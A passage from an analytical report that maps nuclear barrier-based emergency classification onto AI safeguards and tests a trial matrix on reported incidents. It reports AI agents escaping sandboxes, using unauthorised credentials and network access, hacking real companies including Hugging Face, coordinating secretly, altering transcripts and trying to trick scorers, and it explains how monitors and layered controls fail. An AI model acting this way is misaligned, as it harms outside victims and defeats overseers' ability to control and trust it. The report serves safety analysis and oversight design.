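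Under Revision 7, the matrix gives no class at 7:29, because the need for a standby charging pump no longer counts. A later classification would depend on whether emergency core cooling became necessary. Operators started it by hand shortly after 9:00, when the pressurizer level dropped quickly. The inspection team attributed the drop to cooling the plant too fast, which makes the water contract.

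The threshold requires a tube "rupture", which NEI defines as a leak large enough to make emergency core cooling necessary. If the director attributes that need to the leak, the coolant system is in Potential Loss and the plant is in an Alert, about an hour and a half later than under Revision 6. If the director attributes it to the rapid cooling, the matrix still gives no class. Both contributed, because the leak had been removing water and the rapid cooling made the remaining water contract.

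Revision 7 has the advantage of giving a lower class to an accident that turned out to be minor. Monitoring around the plant found no radioactivity above background levels. But nobody knew at 7:29 whether the leak would grow or a steam valve would stick open, and an Alert makes staff available in case something like that happens. If a tube leak of this size had not counted in the matrix under Revision 6, it would still have been an Unusual Event in category S.

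### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi was a boiling water reactor with a Mark I containment. It shut down when the earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011. At about 3:37, the tsunami cut off its alternating-current power and flooded its batteries and switchgear. The control room had lost its water-level readings by about 3:50, according to the chronology of the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

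Under the matrix, the unknown water level would have made this a Site Area Emergency at about 3:50 p.m., more than two hours before the fuel was uncovered. TEPCO later estimated from simulations that the fuel was uncovered at around 6:10 p.m. and that core damage began at around 6:50.

TEPCO reached a similar conclusion under Japan's own emergency rules. At 4:36, the plant's managers reported that they had to assume emergency water injection had failed, because they could not confirm the water level. They withdrew the report about 10 minutes later, when a level reading briefly returned, and made it again shortly after 5:00, when the reading disappeared. The government declared a nuclear emergency at 7:03.

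At 9:19, workers powered a level gauge with temporary batteries. It showed water about 20 centimeters above the top of the fuel. By TEPCO's later estimates, the core had by then been melting for some time. The gauge was wrong because of how it measured the level. It compared the pressure of the water in the vessel with the pressure of a column of water in a reference pipe, which should always stay full:

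measured difference = pressure of the full reference column − pressure of the water in the vessel

A small difference means the vessel is nearly full. As the containment heated up, water in the reference pipe boiled away, which reduced the difference and made the vessel look fuller. Each meter of water lost from the pipe added roughly a meter to the reading. When workers recalibrated the gauge in May, it showed the water more than five meters below the top of the fuel, which was less than four meters long.

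The table shows which class staff would declare under Revision 6 if they believed the gauge, and which they would declare if they decided that they could not determine the level. The barriers are judged anew in each row from the conditions at that time.

| Time | Event | Staff believe the gauge | Staff cannot determine the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:19 p.m., March 11 | Gauge shows water above the fuel | No class | Site Area Emergency |
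| 9:51 p.m. | High radiation leads managers to bar entry to the reactor building | No class, unless staff trace the radiation to a leak or the director uses judgment | General Emergency if staff conclude that the core is being damaged |
| 11:50 p.m. | Containment is above its design pressure | Site Area Emergency if staff blame a coolant leak, otherwise no class | General Emergency if staff conclude that the core is being damaged, otherwise Site Area Emergency |
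| About 2:30 p.m., March 12 | Operators vent the containment | Site Area Emergency if staff blame a coolant leak, otherwise no class | General Emergency |

Staff who believed the gauge would have had no preset reading that classified the cladding as a Loss or Potential Loss, because the containment radiation monitors had no power. Even with the coolant system lost and the containment vented, the matrix would have given only a Site Area Emergency. That was plainly too low, because the containment had reached about 107 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure overnight, against a design pressure of 62 and an estimated failure pressure of 117 for a similar plant.

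The other column reaches a General Emergency because, in Revision 6, an instruction to flood the containment meets the threshold for Loss of the cladding. NEI explains that this wording also covers cases in which operators cannot determine the water level and believe that poor cooling is damaging the core. The same instruction puts the containment into Potential Loss. With the coolant system already lost, the radiation at 9:51 could have been enough for a General Emergency, though still about three hours after the damage began.

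The Emergency Director cannot simply decide that staff may ignore a gauge, because NEI leaves the decision that the level "cannot be determined" to the plant's emergency procedures. US procedures for boiling water reactors include a warning about this kind of error, which can occur when the area around the reference pipe is hotter than the boiling point of water at the reactor's pressure. Operators need a temperature reading to apply the warning, and at Fukushima the instrument that provides it had also lost power.

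Other evidence also counted against the gauge. Its reading rose to nearly 60 centimeters above the fuel by about 10:35 p.m., although nobody had confirmed that any pump was adding water. Meanwhile, radiation in the reactor building was rising. The crew thought a passive cooling system might be working, so neither fact proved the gauge wrong, but together they meant that the reading did not meet NEI's standard of an indication without doubt.

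A trigger outside the matrix, in category S of Revision 6, would have led to a General Emergency sooner than the matrix. It applies when a unit loses all alternating-current power and all vital battery power for 15 minutes. Unit 1 would have met this condition shortly before 4:00 p.m., two hours before the fuel was uncovered, and operators would not have needed to know the water level. The government first ordered an evacuation at 9:23 that evening, for people within three kilometers.

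### Warning time, wording and instruments

At Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the matrix could have given a lower emergency class about two hours before the fuel was uncovered. It would have given the highest class, General Emergency, only after the first serious core damage, about a quarter of an hour later at Three Mile Island and about three hours later at Fukushima. Only the separate trigger for lost power would have produced a General Emergency before any fuel was damaged. At Indian Point, the matrix would have saved no time, because the crew took less than 12 minutes to declare the same class that Revision 6 would have given.

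These results are weaker evidence for the matrix than they may seem. The industry and the NRC built much of the current scheme, and many of the instruments it relies on, in response to Three Mile Island. NEI published Revision 6 twenty months after Fukushima. A scheme should do well on the accidents that shaped it, but it could do worse in a new kind of accident.

The disputes over wording all arise because operators need a diagnosis as well as a reading. They must judge whether they could stop a leak ("unisolable"), why a pump had to start ("required by"), and what raised the pressure in the containment ("due to RCS leakage", where RCS is the reactor coolant system). Mlynczak and Stern wanted to avoid requiring a diagnosis. The extra words prevent false alarms, but they are hardest to apply early in an accident, when the crew knows least about the cause. Revision 7's subcooling threshold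 needs no diagnosis, and it works best of the thresholds at Three Mile Island.

Revision 6 has a rule for an unknown water level but not for a gauge that comes back with a plausible, false reading, as the one at Fukushima did. Better wording would not have corrected the gauge, so the emergency class depended on whether someone compared it with the radiation readings and was willing to overrule it.

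## Which AI safeguards could count as barriers

Nuclear plants can classify an accident by counting barriers because the cladding, the coolant system and the containment share four properties:

1. **They lie in series around one hazard.** Fission products in the core have to get through or around all three to reach the public.
2. **Each is enough alone.** Any one barrier that stays intact prevents a significant release.
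3. **Their failures are largely separate.** Metal tubes and a concrete building rarely fail for the same reason at the same moment.
4. **Operators can read their status during an accident.** Temperatures, pressures and radiation levels show roughly what has happened to each one.

The nuclear barriers have exceptions, such as steam generator leaks, long power losses and the false gauge reading at Fukushima. NEI could handle most of these with shared thresholds and extra triggers because there were few enough to write down. AI safeguards do not have to be perfect barriers either, but their exceptions must also be few enough to write down and handle.

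AI developers and researchers often describe their protections as layers, though they use the word loosely. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists four: training, tools such as filters that work while people use a model, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm. The third layer includes watermarks, hidden marks that help people trace AI-generated content. A watermark may help an investigator, but it is not a barrier because it doesn't block anything. A safeguard layer can be counted only if it is one of several protections that must all fail for harm to occur.

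### Safeguards against misuse

The best-documented example concerns biological weapons. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help people make such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures for Claude Opus 4. The company's standard calls for "a series of defensive layers", each meant to catch attempts that got past the previous one.

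Refusal training, which Anthropic already used on earlier models, teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate language models that check what users write and what the model answers, and they can block an answer immediately. Account monitoring examines conversations afterward, and the developer can then restrict or close an account. The table compares these layers with the four properties.

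| Layer | In series around one hazard | Enough alone | Fails separately | Status readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Not reliably | Partly; classifiers are language models too | Mostly through tests before release |
| Input and output classifiers | Yes, for the topics and users they cover | Possibly, for a narrow topic | Partly; they have their own training | Yes, but with a delay |
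| Account monitoring and enforcement | Yes, if the harm takes many conversations | Only if the developer acts before the user has enough help | Partly; people can review cases, but they depend on automated detection | Poorly; the developer cannot count what it missed |

Input and output classifiers count as one layer here because Anthropic trains both from the same written rules about which uses to block. A mistake in the rules could affect both.

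The layers are in series for an ordinary user of the developer's own service, but not for everyone. Anthropic exempts some vetted organizations from certain classifiers because legitimate science can overlap with dangerous uses. It still monitors these users and can turn the classifiers back on. The exemption resembles a containment valve that operators open on purpose. A single status for the classifiers would be wrong for either the exempt users or everyone else. The classifiers also covered only biological weapons at first, so a chemical weapons request faced one fewer layer.

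No layer is reliable enough alone. For prompt injection, where an attacker writes inputs to get around a model's safeguards, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten attempts succeed about half the time. However, one successful attempt doesn't necessarily mean that a layer has failed at its main purpose. According to Anthropic's experts, most ways a model could contribute to such weapons involve long projects with repeated requests for help. Anthropic's safeguards are not meant to stop someone from learning one widely available fact.

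Anthropic therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably defeat a system's safeguards, and is most concerned about those that draw out detailed, accurate answers to most of the questions in a field. Such a jailbreak is closer to Loss of the cladding, whereas a single harmful answer is closer to a pinhole in one fuel tube. NEI's thresholds allow for a few defective tubes because a plant can run with them.

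Account monitoring can also be a barrier, even though it acts after the model has answered, because these projects take so long. Closing an account after three days prevents most of the help that someone would need over several weeks, but it is too late if one answer is enough. Anthropic's aim of strengthening its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a new jailbreak has the same limit.

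Anthropic checks the classifiers in several ways. It estimates how often harmful exchanges get through by using offline monitors, which are more accurate than the real-time ones because they have more time and computing power. This is like taking a coolant sample, which is slower than reading a temperature sensor but more direct. Anthropic also pays outside researchers to report universal jailbreaks and has security firms watch public forums and black markets for them.

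These checks can find only failures that someone or something detects. Damaged cladding releases radioactive iodine whatever the cause, but a harmful answer that every monitor misses produces no alarm. Offline monitoring is also both a barrier and the main way to tell whether another barrier, the classifiers, is working, so the developer loses both functions at once if the monitoring stops working.

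### Safeguards around an AI agent in a laboratory

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. AI laboratories use them in their own research, for example to write code and run experiments. Here the danger comes from the agent itself, which may take harmful actions that nobody authorized.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes defenses for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. When staff begin using a model internally, OpenAI monitors it closely and tests its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. These measures fit into three layers.

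| Layer | In series around one hazard | Enough alone | Fails separately | Status readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behavior | Yes | In principle, but nobody can show that it will hold | Partly; a monitoring model may have similar weaknesses | Through tests and audits, which have known limits |
| Monitoring that can block actions | Yes, for the activity it covers | Only if it acts before the harm | Partly; it may review text that the agent wrote | Partly, through simulated attacks and audits |
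| Isolation and permissions | Yes, for actions outside the permitted area | Often, if the boundary has no gaps | Mostly; it does not depend on the model's intentions | Staff can check settings but not unknown flaws |

Isolation is the AI safeguard closest to a containment building. An agent that cannot reach a system cannot damage it, whether it misbehaves because of a mistake, bad training or a malicious instruction. But agents often need some outside access to do useful work. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, gave agents internet access in a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, and the institute has since tightened access and added real-time monitoring.

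Isolation also does little to prevent harm from an agent's work itself. If an agent writes faulty safety code and a researcher uses it, isolation doesn't help because the code is allowed to leave the sandbox. Only trained behavior and monitoring remain as barriers to that harm. The number of barriers therefore depends on which harm the developer is trying to prevent, whereas a reactor has the same three barriers around the core whatever starts the accident.

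Monitoring counts as a barrier only if it can lead to action in time. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that a detection can trigger either an automatic safeguard or human review, which can differ greatly in speed. In one OpenAI case, the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A response that takes hours may be fast enough to stop a slow project, but not an action that takes seconds.

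A monitoring system can also contain several steps that its developer calls layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four before the human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews its behavior, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation. Suppose each step examined only the cases that the previous one flagged and passed on 90 percent of the real problems. People would then see about 66 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Four independent barriers that each stopped 90 percent of problems would miss one in 10,000. Steps that each filter the previous step's alarms can save time and reduce false alarms, but they should count as one barrier.

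The status of monitoring may be getting harder to determine. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity was monitored in July 2026. According to Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, the evaluation organization METR estimated that roughly 75 to 94 percent of one kind of traffic was eligible for monitoring.

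Incomplete coverage makes barriers harder to count. A monitor that covers 90 percent of agents is a barrier for those agents only. A developer would therefore need to know which layers apply to a particular agent before assigning a status to any of them.

Trained behavior is even harder to measure. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to provoke bad behavior, and explains where each falls short. A model may recognize a fixed test and behave differently, for example. Fixed tests provide useful evidence, but like a containment leak test done during a shutdown, they don't show the barrier's condition during an accident.

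### Training methods that can fail together

A developer that trains a model in several different ways might hope to count each method as a barrier. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether such methods have separate weaknesses. They compared seven methods with seven conditions that could make them fail:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost of safety, including weaker performance.
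- AI capabilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model behaves well in training but carries the lessons over to new situations in a dangerous way.

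The next table counts the conditions in Dung and Mai's results. The last column compares each method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training current models.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Number shared with human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | The model learns from people's ratings of its answers | 5 | Not applicable |
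| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 | 5 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 5 |
| AI debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear | 4 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 2 |
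| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the combined result | 2 | 1 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear | 0, and 1 unclear |

Every condition that could defeat human feedback could also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization. All three fit into the usual process of building a model and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Using them together therefore adds little protection in the conditions that matter most. Debate and representation engineering are a better pair, because the only weakness they share is dangerous behavior in new situations. Whether developers can combine them in practice is still uncertain.

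Scientist AI and iterated amplification also have few clear weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect them to cost the most. Private laboratories have a strong reason to avoid them, because a laboratory that used them might fall behind its competitors.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it does not measure how often methods fail together. They list a condition for a method if it creates more than a negligible chance of failure, so one method may still work when another fails under the same condition. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, which they mark as safe from deception and collusion in their table but describe in the text as possibly prone to both. If the text is right, the method has four weaknesses instead of two.

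Even so, the overlap is a good reason to count all of a model's training as one barrier. The matrix likewise treats cladding as a single barrier, although it consists of thousands of tubes. Dung and Mai leave monitoring and similar controls out of their comparison, but consider them promising additions because they work differently.

Different kinds of layers can also share weaknesses. Classifiers and many monitors are language models, so a flaw in how such models learn could affect both the agent and the model reviewing it. Isolation is less exposed to this, but one mistake in the permissions could give an agent access to both an outside system and the software that monitors it, weakening both isolation and monitoring.

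Layering can still help. Dung and Mai compare one method that fails once in 100 cases with ten weaker methods that each fail once in ten. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten cases if they always failed together, which is worse than the single method.

The truth is probably between these extremes. Under the beta-factor model, if a tenth of each weak method's failures share a cause with the other nine methods, all ten fail together about once in 100 cases. That is far more often than once in 10 billion, but a tenth as often as a single weak method fails. Nobody has a single method reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, so partial protection from several is valuable. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change, and often giving research priority to methods with unusual weaknesses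 over more reliable ones that share weaknesses with methods developers already use.

### Theft or release of the model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic warns that thieves could do this on their own computers, avoiding its monitoring and safeguards. Theft is therefore a bypass, like a steam generator leak that carries coolant out of an undamaged containment building.

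Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's systems, so they do not protect a stolen copy of the model. Refusal training is part of the weights and is stolen with them, but it would be unwise to rely on it because the thief can modify the model without the developer's oversight. In the laboratory setting, a copy running elsewhere is also outside the developer's sandbox and monitoring.

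The developer's readings might not change after a model is stolen. The classifiers would still block requests from ordinary customers, and every layer could look intact while the stolen copy ran without any of them. A status table would have to count the theft against each layer the copy avoids. A theft is harder to reverse than most nuclear bypasses, because operators may be able to close a valve on a leaking pipe, but a developer cannot recall a copy.

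Anthropic puts separate protections around its model weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires automatically. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which gives staff more time to notice if someone is copying them. For example, copying a terabyte would take less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second but more than 11 days at 1 megabyte a second.

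Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, terrorist groups and insiders who lack access to the systems that process the weights, among others, but not against the most capable government hackers or insiders who have that access or can request it. Against such an attacker, an apparently intact security system would be weak evidence that the weights were safe.

Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. Bengio and colleagues note that this benefits research and transparency, but also lets people use and change these open-weight models without the original developer's control. Most of the layers in the misuse table are therefore missing from the start, and no single organization can check the layers' status or declare an emergency for every copy.

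Removing harmful topics from the training data can still help. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that it protects open-weight models better than some later changes. In terms of Mlynczak and Stern's formula for the dose from a reactor accident, this reduces the source instead of adding a barrier, because the model has less dangerous knowledge to release, whoever holds the weights.

### Attackers and models that adapt

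Fission products move through whatever openings heat and pressure create, and holding them back once does not make a valve weaker the next time. Attackers, however, can look for a way past an AI safeguard, learn from each failure, try again and share what works.

An attacker is more likely to get past a safeguard after more attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, and at least one in a set of ten succeeds half the time, then each attempt has about a 7 percent chance. The probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 97 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from earlier ones may do better. A layer classified as intact could therefore fail later the same day even if the layer itself had not changed.

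Nuclear emergency plans already deal with intelligent opponents. An armed attack has its own triggers, so planners need the barrier matrix only to record which barriers still work, not to predict what attackers will do. An attacker's persistence can also help the defender, because each attempt on the developer's service gives the monitors another chance to notice. The defender loses that advantage if the attacker has a copy of the model's weights.

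An adaptive model is a harder problem because it might interfere with the evidence. At Fukushima, other readings could cast doubt on the false gauge, but an agent evading detection might try to make several records agree. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that observing such an agent helps only if the agent cannot undermine the observation.

Rein recommends treating everything the agent writes, including its reasoning, as untrusted, and protecting the systems that record and display that output as critical security equipment. A barrier scheme could likewise require evidence from a record that the agent cannot change. Revision 7 similarly requires a second sign of a coolant leak besides high containment radiation.

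According to Rein, current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehavior, and recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in logs and written reasoning. This is a good reason to try a status scheme now, but a weaker reason to rely on the same kind of evidence with more capable models.

### Safeguards that change with each release

A containment building stays in service for decades, and NEI took almost 12 years to move from Revision 6 to Revision 7. AI safeguards change much faster. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, presents a new version of the company's classifiers about a year after the original. The original added 23 percent to computing costs and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. The new version costs much less to run, makes fewer false refusals and resists attacks better. Anthropic says it has also worked to improve its wider set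 of safeguards since introducing them in May 2025.

The models behind the safeguards also change, so a threshold that was right for one model may be wrong for the next. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it wants to work toward safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. It expects it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers did not plan for.

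The constant change in AI safeguards has an advantage, because a developer can retrain a weak classifier in days or weeks, while a plant cannot restore broken cladding that way. The changes also do not rule out a common scheme. AI developers could keep one definition of Loss for a classifier and recalculate the readings for every release, much as each plant fills in its own values in NEI's scheme.

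Nuclear engineers can often draw on years of experience with the same equipment, but a new classifier has no operating history. The developer would have to rely on tests before release instead, and repeat them whenever the model or the safeguard changed substantially. Until the tests were complete, the developer could consider the safeguard potentially lost, like a nuclear barrier that staff cannot monitor.

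## A trial matrix for AI safeguards, tested on reported incidents

The matrix below is an illustration made for this report, and no laboratory uses it. For an AI agent working inside a laboratory, the matrix assigns a status to each of three safeguard layers: the agent's trained behavior, the monitoring of its actions, and the isolation that limits what it can reach.

Of the plans described in the incident reports, OpenAI's is the closest to the trial matrix. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI began developing severity levels, each with its own response, for signs of misalignment such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorized coordination between agents. Those levels would be based on the agents' behavior, while the trial matrix is based on how many layers still work.

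### Thresholds for the three layers

Meeting any one condition is enough to change a layer's status. An asterisk marks an invented number.

| Layer | Potential Loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behavior | Agents that should work separately exchange messages or tools; an agent looks for a way around a control that has just blocked it; in simulated tests, the model takes a severely harmful action in more than 50 percent* of runs | An agent uses credentials, administrator rights or network access that nobody gave it; an agent keeps attacking a system despite clear evidence that the system is real and outside the exercise |
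| Monitoring | Thirty minutes after an alert, staff have neither shown that it is false nor paused the activity; a monitor flags less than half* as many harmful actions when it can read the agent's reasoning as when it cannot | No live monitor can block the agent or alert someone; a violation has continued for two hours* without anyone stopping it; an agent has falsified records that monitors rely on |
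| Isolation | An agent controls the machine or service around its sandbox but has reached nothing outside its permitted area; staff find a flaw that an agent could use to get out | An open path leads outside the permitted area; an agent has reached a system outside it |

The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's new practice, under which teams that receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they cannot establish within that time that the alert is false. The isolation conditions follow Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.

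The 50 percent threshold is invented, and the choice of number can change which models are classified as a Potential Loss. In a simulated hacking exercise, Anthropic found that eight of its models took at least one severely harmful action in 12 to 82 percent of runs, depending on the model. A threshold of 10 percent would put all eight in Potential Loss, while 50 percent puts only Claude Mythos 5 there. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior.

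A single failed attempt to get past a restriction does not count. Agents look for shortcuts so often in training that a laboratory might never leave an Alert if it counted every failed attempt. NEI set its coolant-activity threshold above ordinary iodine spikes for a similar reason.

Trained behavior takes the place of the fuel cladding, monitoring takes the place of the coolant system, and isolation takes the place of the containment. The nuclear counting rule applies unchanged. An incident is an Alert if it affects only trained behavior or only monitoring, a Site Area Emergency if it affects any two layers, and a General Emergency if two layers are in Loss and the third is also affected. As with the containment, an incident that affects only isolation has no class.

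One action can count against two layers. If an agent uses forbidden network access to reach an outside system, both its training and its isolation have failed. Similarly, low water in a boiling water reactor counts against both the cladding and the coolant system.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI ran them without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic review it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure their full ability.

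The agents had no direct internet access, but they could get software packages from Artifactory, a storage service inside OpenAI's research network. They used flaws in this service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on a message board they had improvised in Artifactory, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

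The table compares the class an analyst can assign now with the class staff could have assigned from what they knew at the time. Dates are in Coordinated Universal Time where OpenAI gives exact times.

| Date | Event | What staff knew | Class with hindsight | Class from what staff knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | General Emergency | Site Area Emergency, or General Emergency if the activity continued for two hours |
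| June 27 | Agents have had administrator control of Artifactory since the day before | Responders traced an alert to the test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a stepping stone in the network | General Emergency | Site Area Emergency, or General Emergency on a broader reading |
| July 5 | Artifactory has stopped working after heavy agent activity | Responders found the administrator-level takeover | General Emergency | General Emergency |
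| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | Staff had blocked the flaws they knew about | Alert | Alert |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw and start a new message board | Nothing | General Emergency | Alert |
| July 11 | Agents first break into Hugging Face's systems | Nothing | General Emergency | Alert |
| July 19 | Agents gain control of more of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests | General Emergency | Site Area Emergency |
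| July 20 | Staff investigate the agents' files and accounts | OpenAI's agents were probably behind the Hugging Face intrusion | General Emergency | General Emergency |

Staff had enough information to declare a Site Area Emergency on June 27, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The message board put trained behavior into Potential Loss, and the use of Artifactory as a stepping stone did the same for isolation. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Once the test had continued for two hours, monitoring would also have been in Loss, because that layer includes the human response.

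Whether June 27 was a General Emergency depends on wording, as with the "unisolable" leak at Three Mile Island. If the stepping stone gave agents access that nobody had granted, the trained behavior barrier was also in Loss. The responders may not have known enough to decide.

A status sheet could have helped teams combine what they knew. One team noticed the forbidden internet access in May, and responders identified the message board in June. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the board or how significant the communication was.

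The Alert on July 7 assumes that staff would have kept trained behavior classified as a Loss. They had repaired part of the isolation by rebuilding Artifactory and removing shared credentials, but neither change repaired the model, much as cooling a reactor core doesn't repair broken cladding. OpenAI later found that the research model had been in training while agents had access to the unintended message board and the internet.

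No layer held throughout the attack. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on July 9, but the agent then found another way. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it about them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know its agents were carrying out the attack.

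The evidence about the agents is stronger than the evidence about the staff. Wijk and colleagues read transcripts independently, but almost all of the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, and their review did not cover OpenAI's response. The account of what staff knew in May, June and early July comes from OpenAI alone.

The two investigations also seem to differ on whether the agents falsified the records. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small alterations made by agents, such as a different command from the one the agent had run. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators may have examined different records or attempts. If the monitors read falsified transcripts, that alone would put monitoring into Loss.

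The 700 attackers were a small minority of the agents in the test. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, the attackers were 3.5 percent of them, which is within the 2 to 5 percent of damaged cladding that NEI treats as a Loss. But agents, unlike fuel tubes, can recruit one another, and these agents shared tools and credentials, so a few could make many others more dangerous. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* records that at least one agent refused to join, but its refusal did not protect anyone from the rest.

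### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In August the company found a fourth, from January.

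In each case, an outside partner had built an exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and neither company had noticed.

| Model | What it did to real systems | How it responded to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that the internet was simulated |
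| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data | Recognized that the company was real but continued |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took administrator control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Almost never considered that the target might be unrelated to the exercise |

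With hindsight, all four incidents were General Emergencies. The open path put isolation in Loss, and monitoring was also in Loss because no live monitor intervened. The exercises therefore began as Site Area Emergencies, before Claude had done anything. They became General Emergencies when the models used access that nobody had given them, because trained behavior had then failed too.

Based on what the staff knew, the class would have been only an Alert. They had chosen to run the tests without the usual safeguards and relied mostly on reviewing a sample of transcripts afterward, but they believed the environment was sealed. The first two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either.

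That Alert is awkward because it would apply to every unmonitored test from the moment the test began. NEI avoids a similar problem by not using its matrix for a cold reactor, where crews open barriers on purpose. That exemption suits hacking tests less well, because a cold reactor is less dangerous than a hot one, while a hacking test draws out a model's most dangerous abilities. A better solution would be a condition for starting the test, like the operating limits in a plant's license. Nobody could switch off the usual monitoring unless another live monitor was running and someone had checked the isolation.

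The top class also hides large differences between incidents, because a count of failed layers cannot distinguish incidents in which all three failed. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved agents working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. OpenAI's involved hundreds of agents working together.

The internal research model's decision to stop does not restore the status of its trained behavior, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5 percent of the time. The early Opus 4.6 model tried to end the exercise eight times after accidentally making its target unreachable, but a mistake in Anthropic's test setup blocked that safer choice. Its later attacks still put trained behavior into Loss.

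In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By September, after rerunning the models with altered evidence and examining their internal activity, it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in a biased way and took reckless actions to complete their tasks. Applying the trial matrix would not have required this diagnosis, because the transcripts already showed in July that the models had used outsiders' credentials, which is enough for Loss.

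In the reruns, one of Anthropic's offline monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. The second Potential Loss condition for monitoring is based on this result.

Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input does not always work, however. For the internal research model, the monitor flagged the harm only because the model had written about it, and flagged nothing when given only the actions and their results. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, built to detect sandbox escapes, reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. It designed them after learning of the incidents, so it is less certain how well they would detect a new kind of failure.

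### Treating an unknown status as Potential Loss

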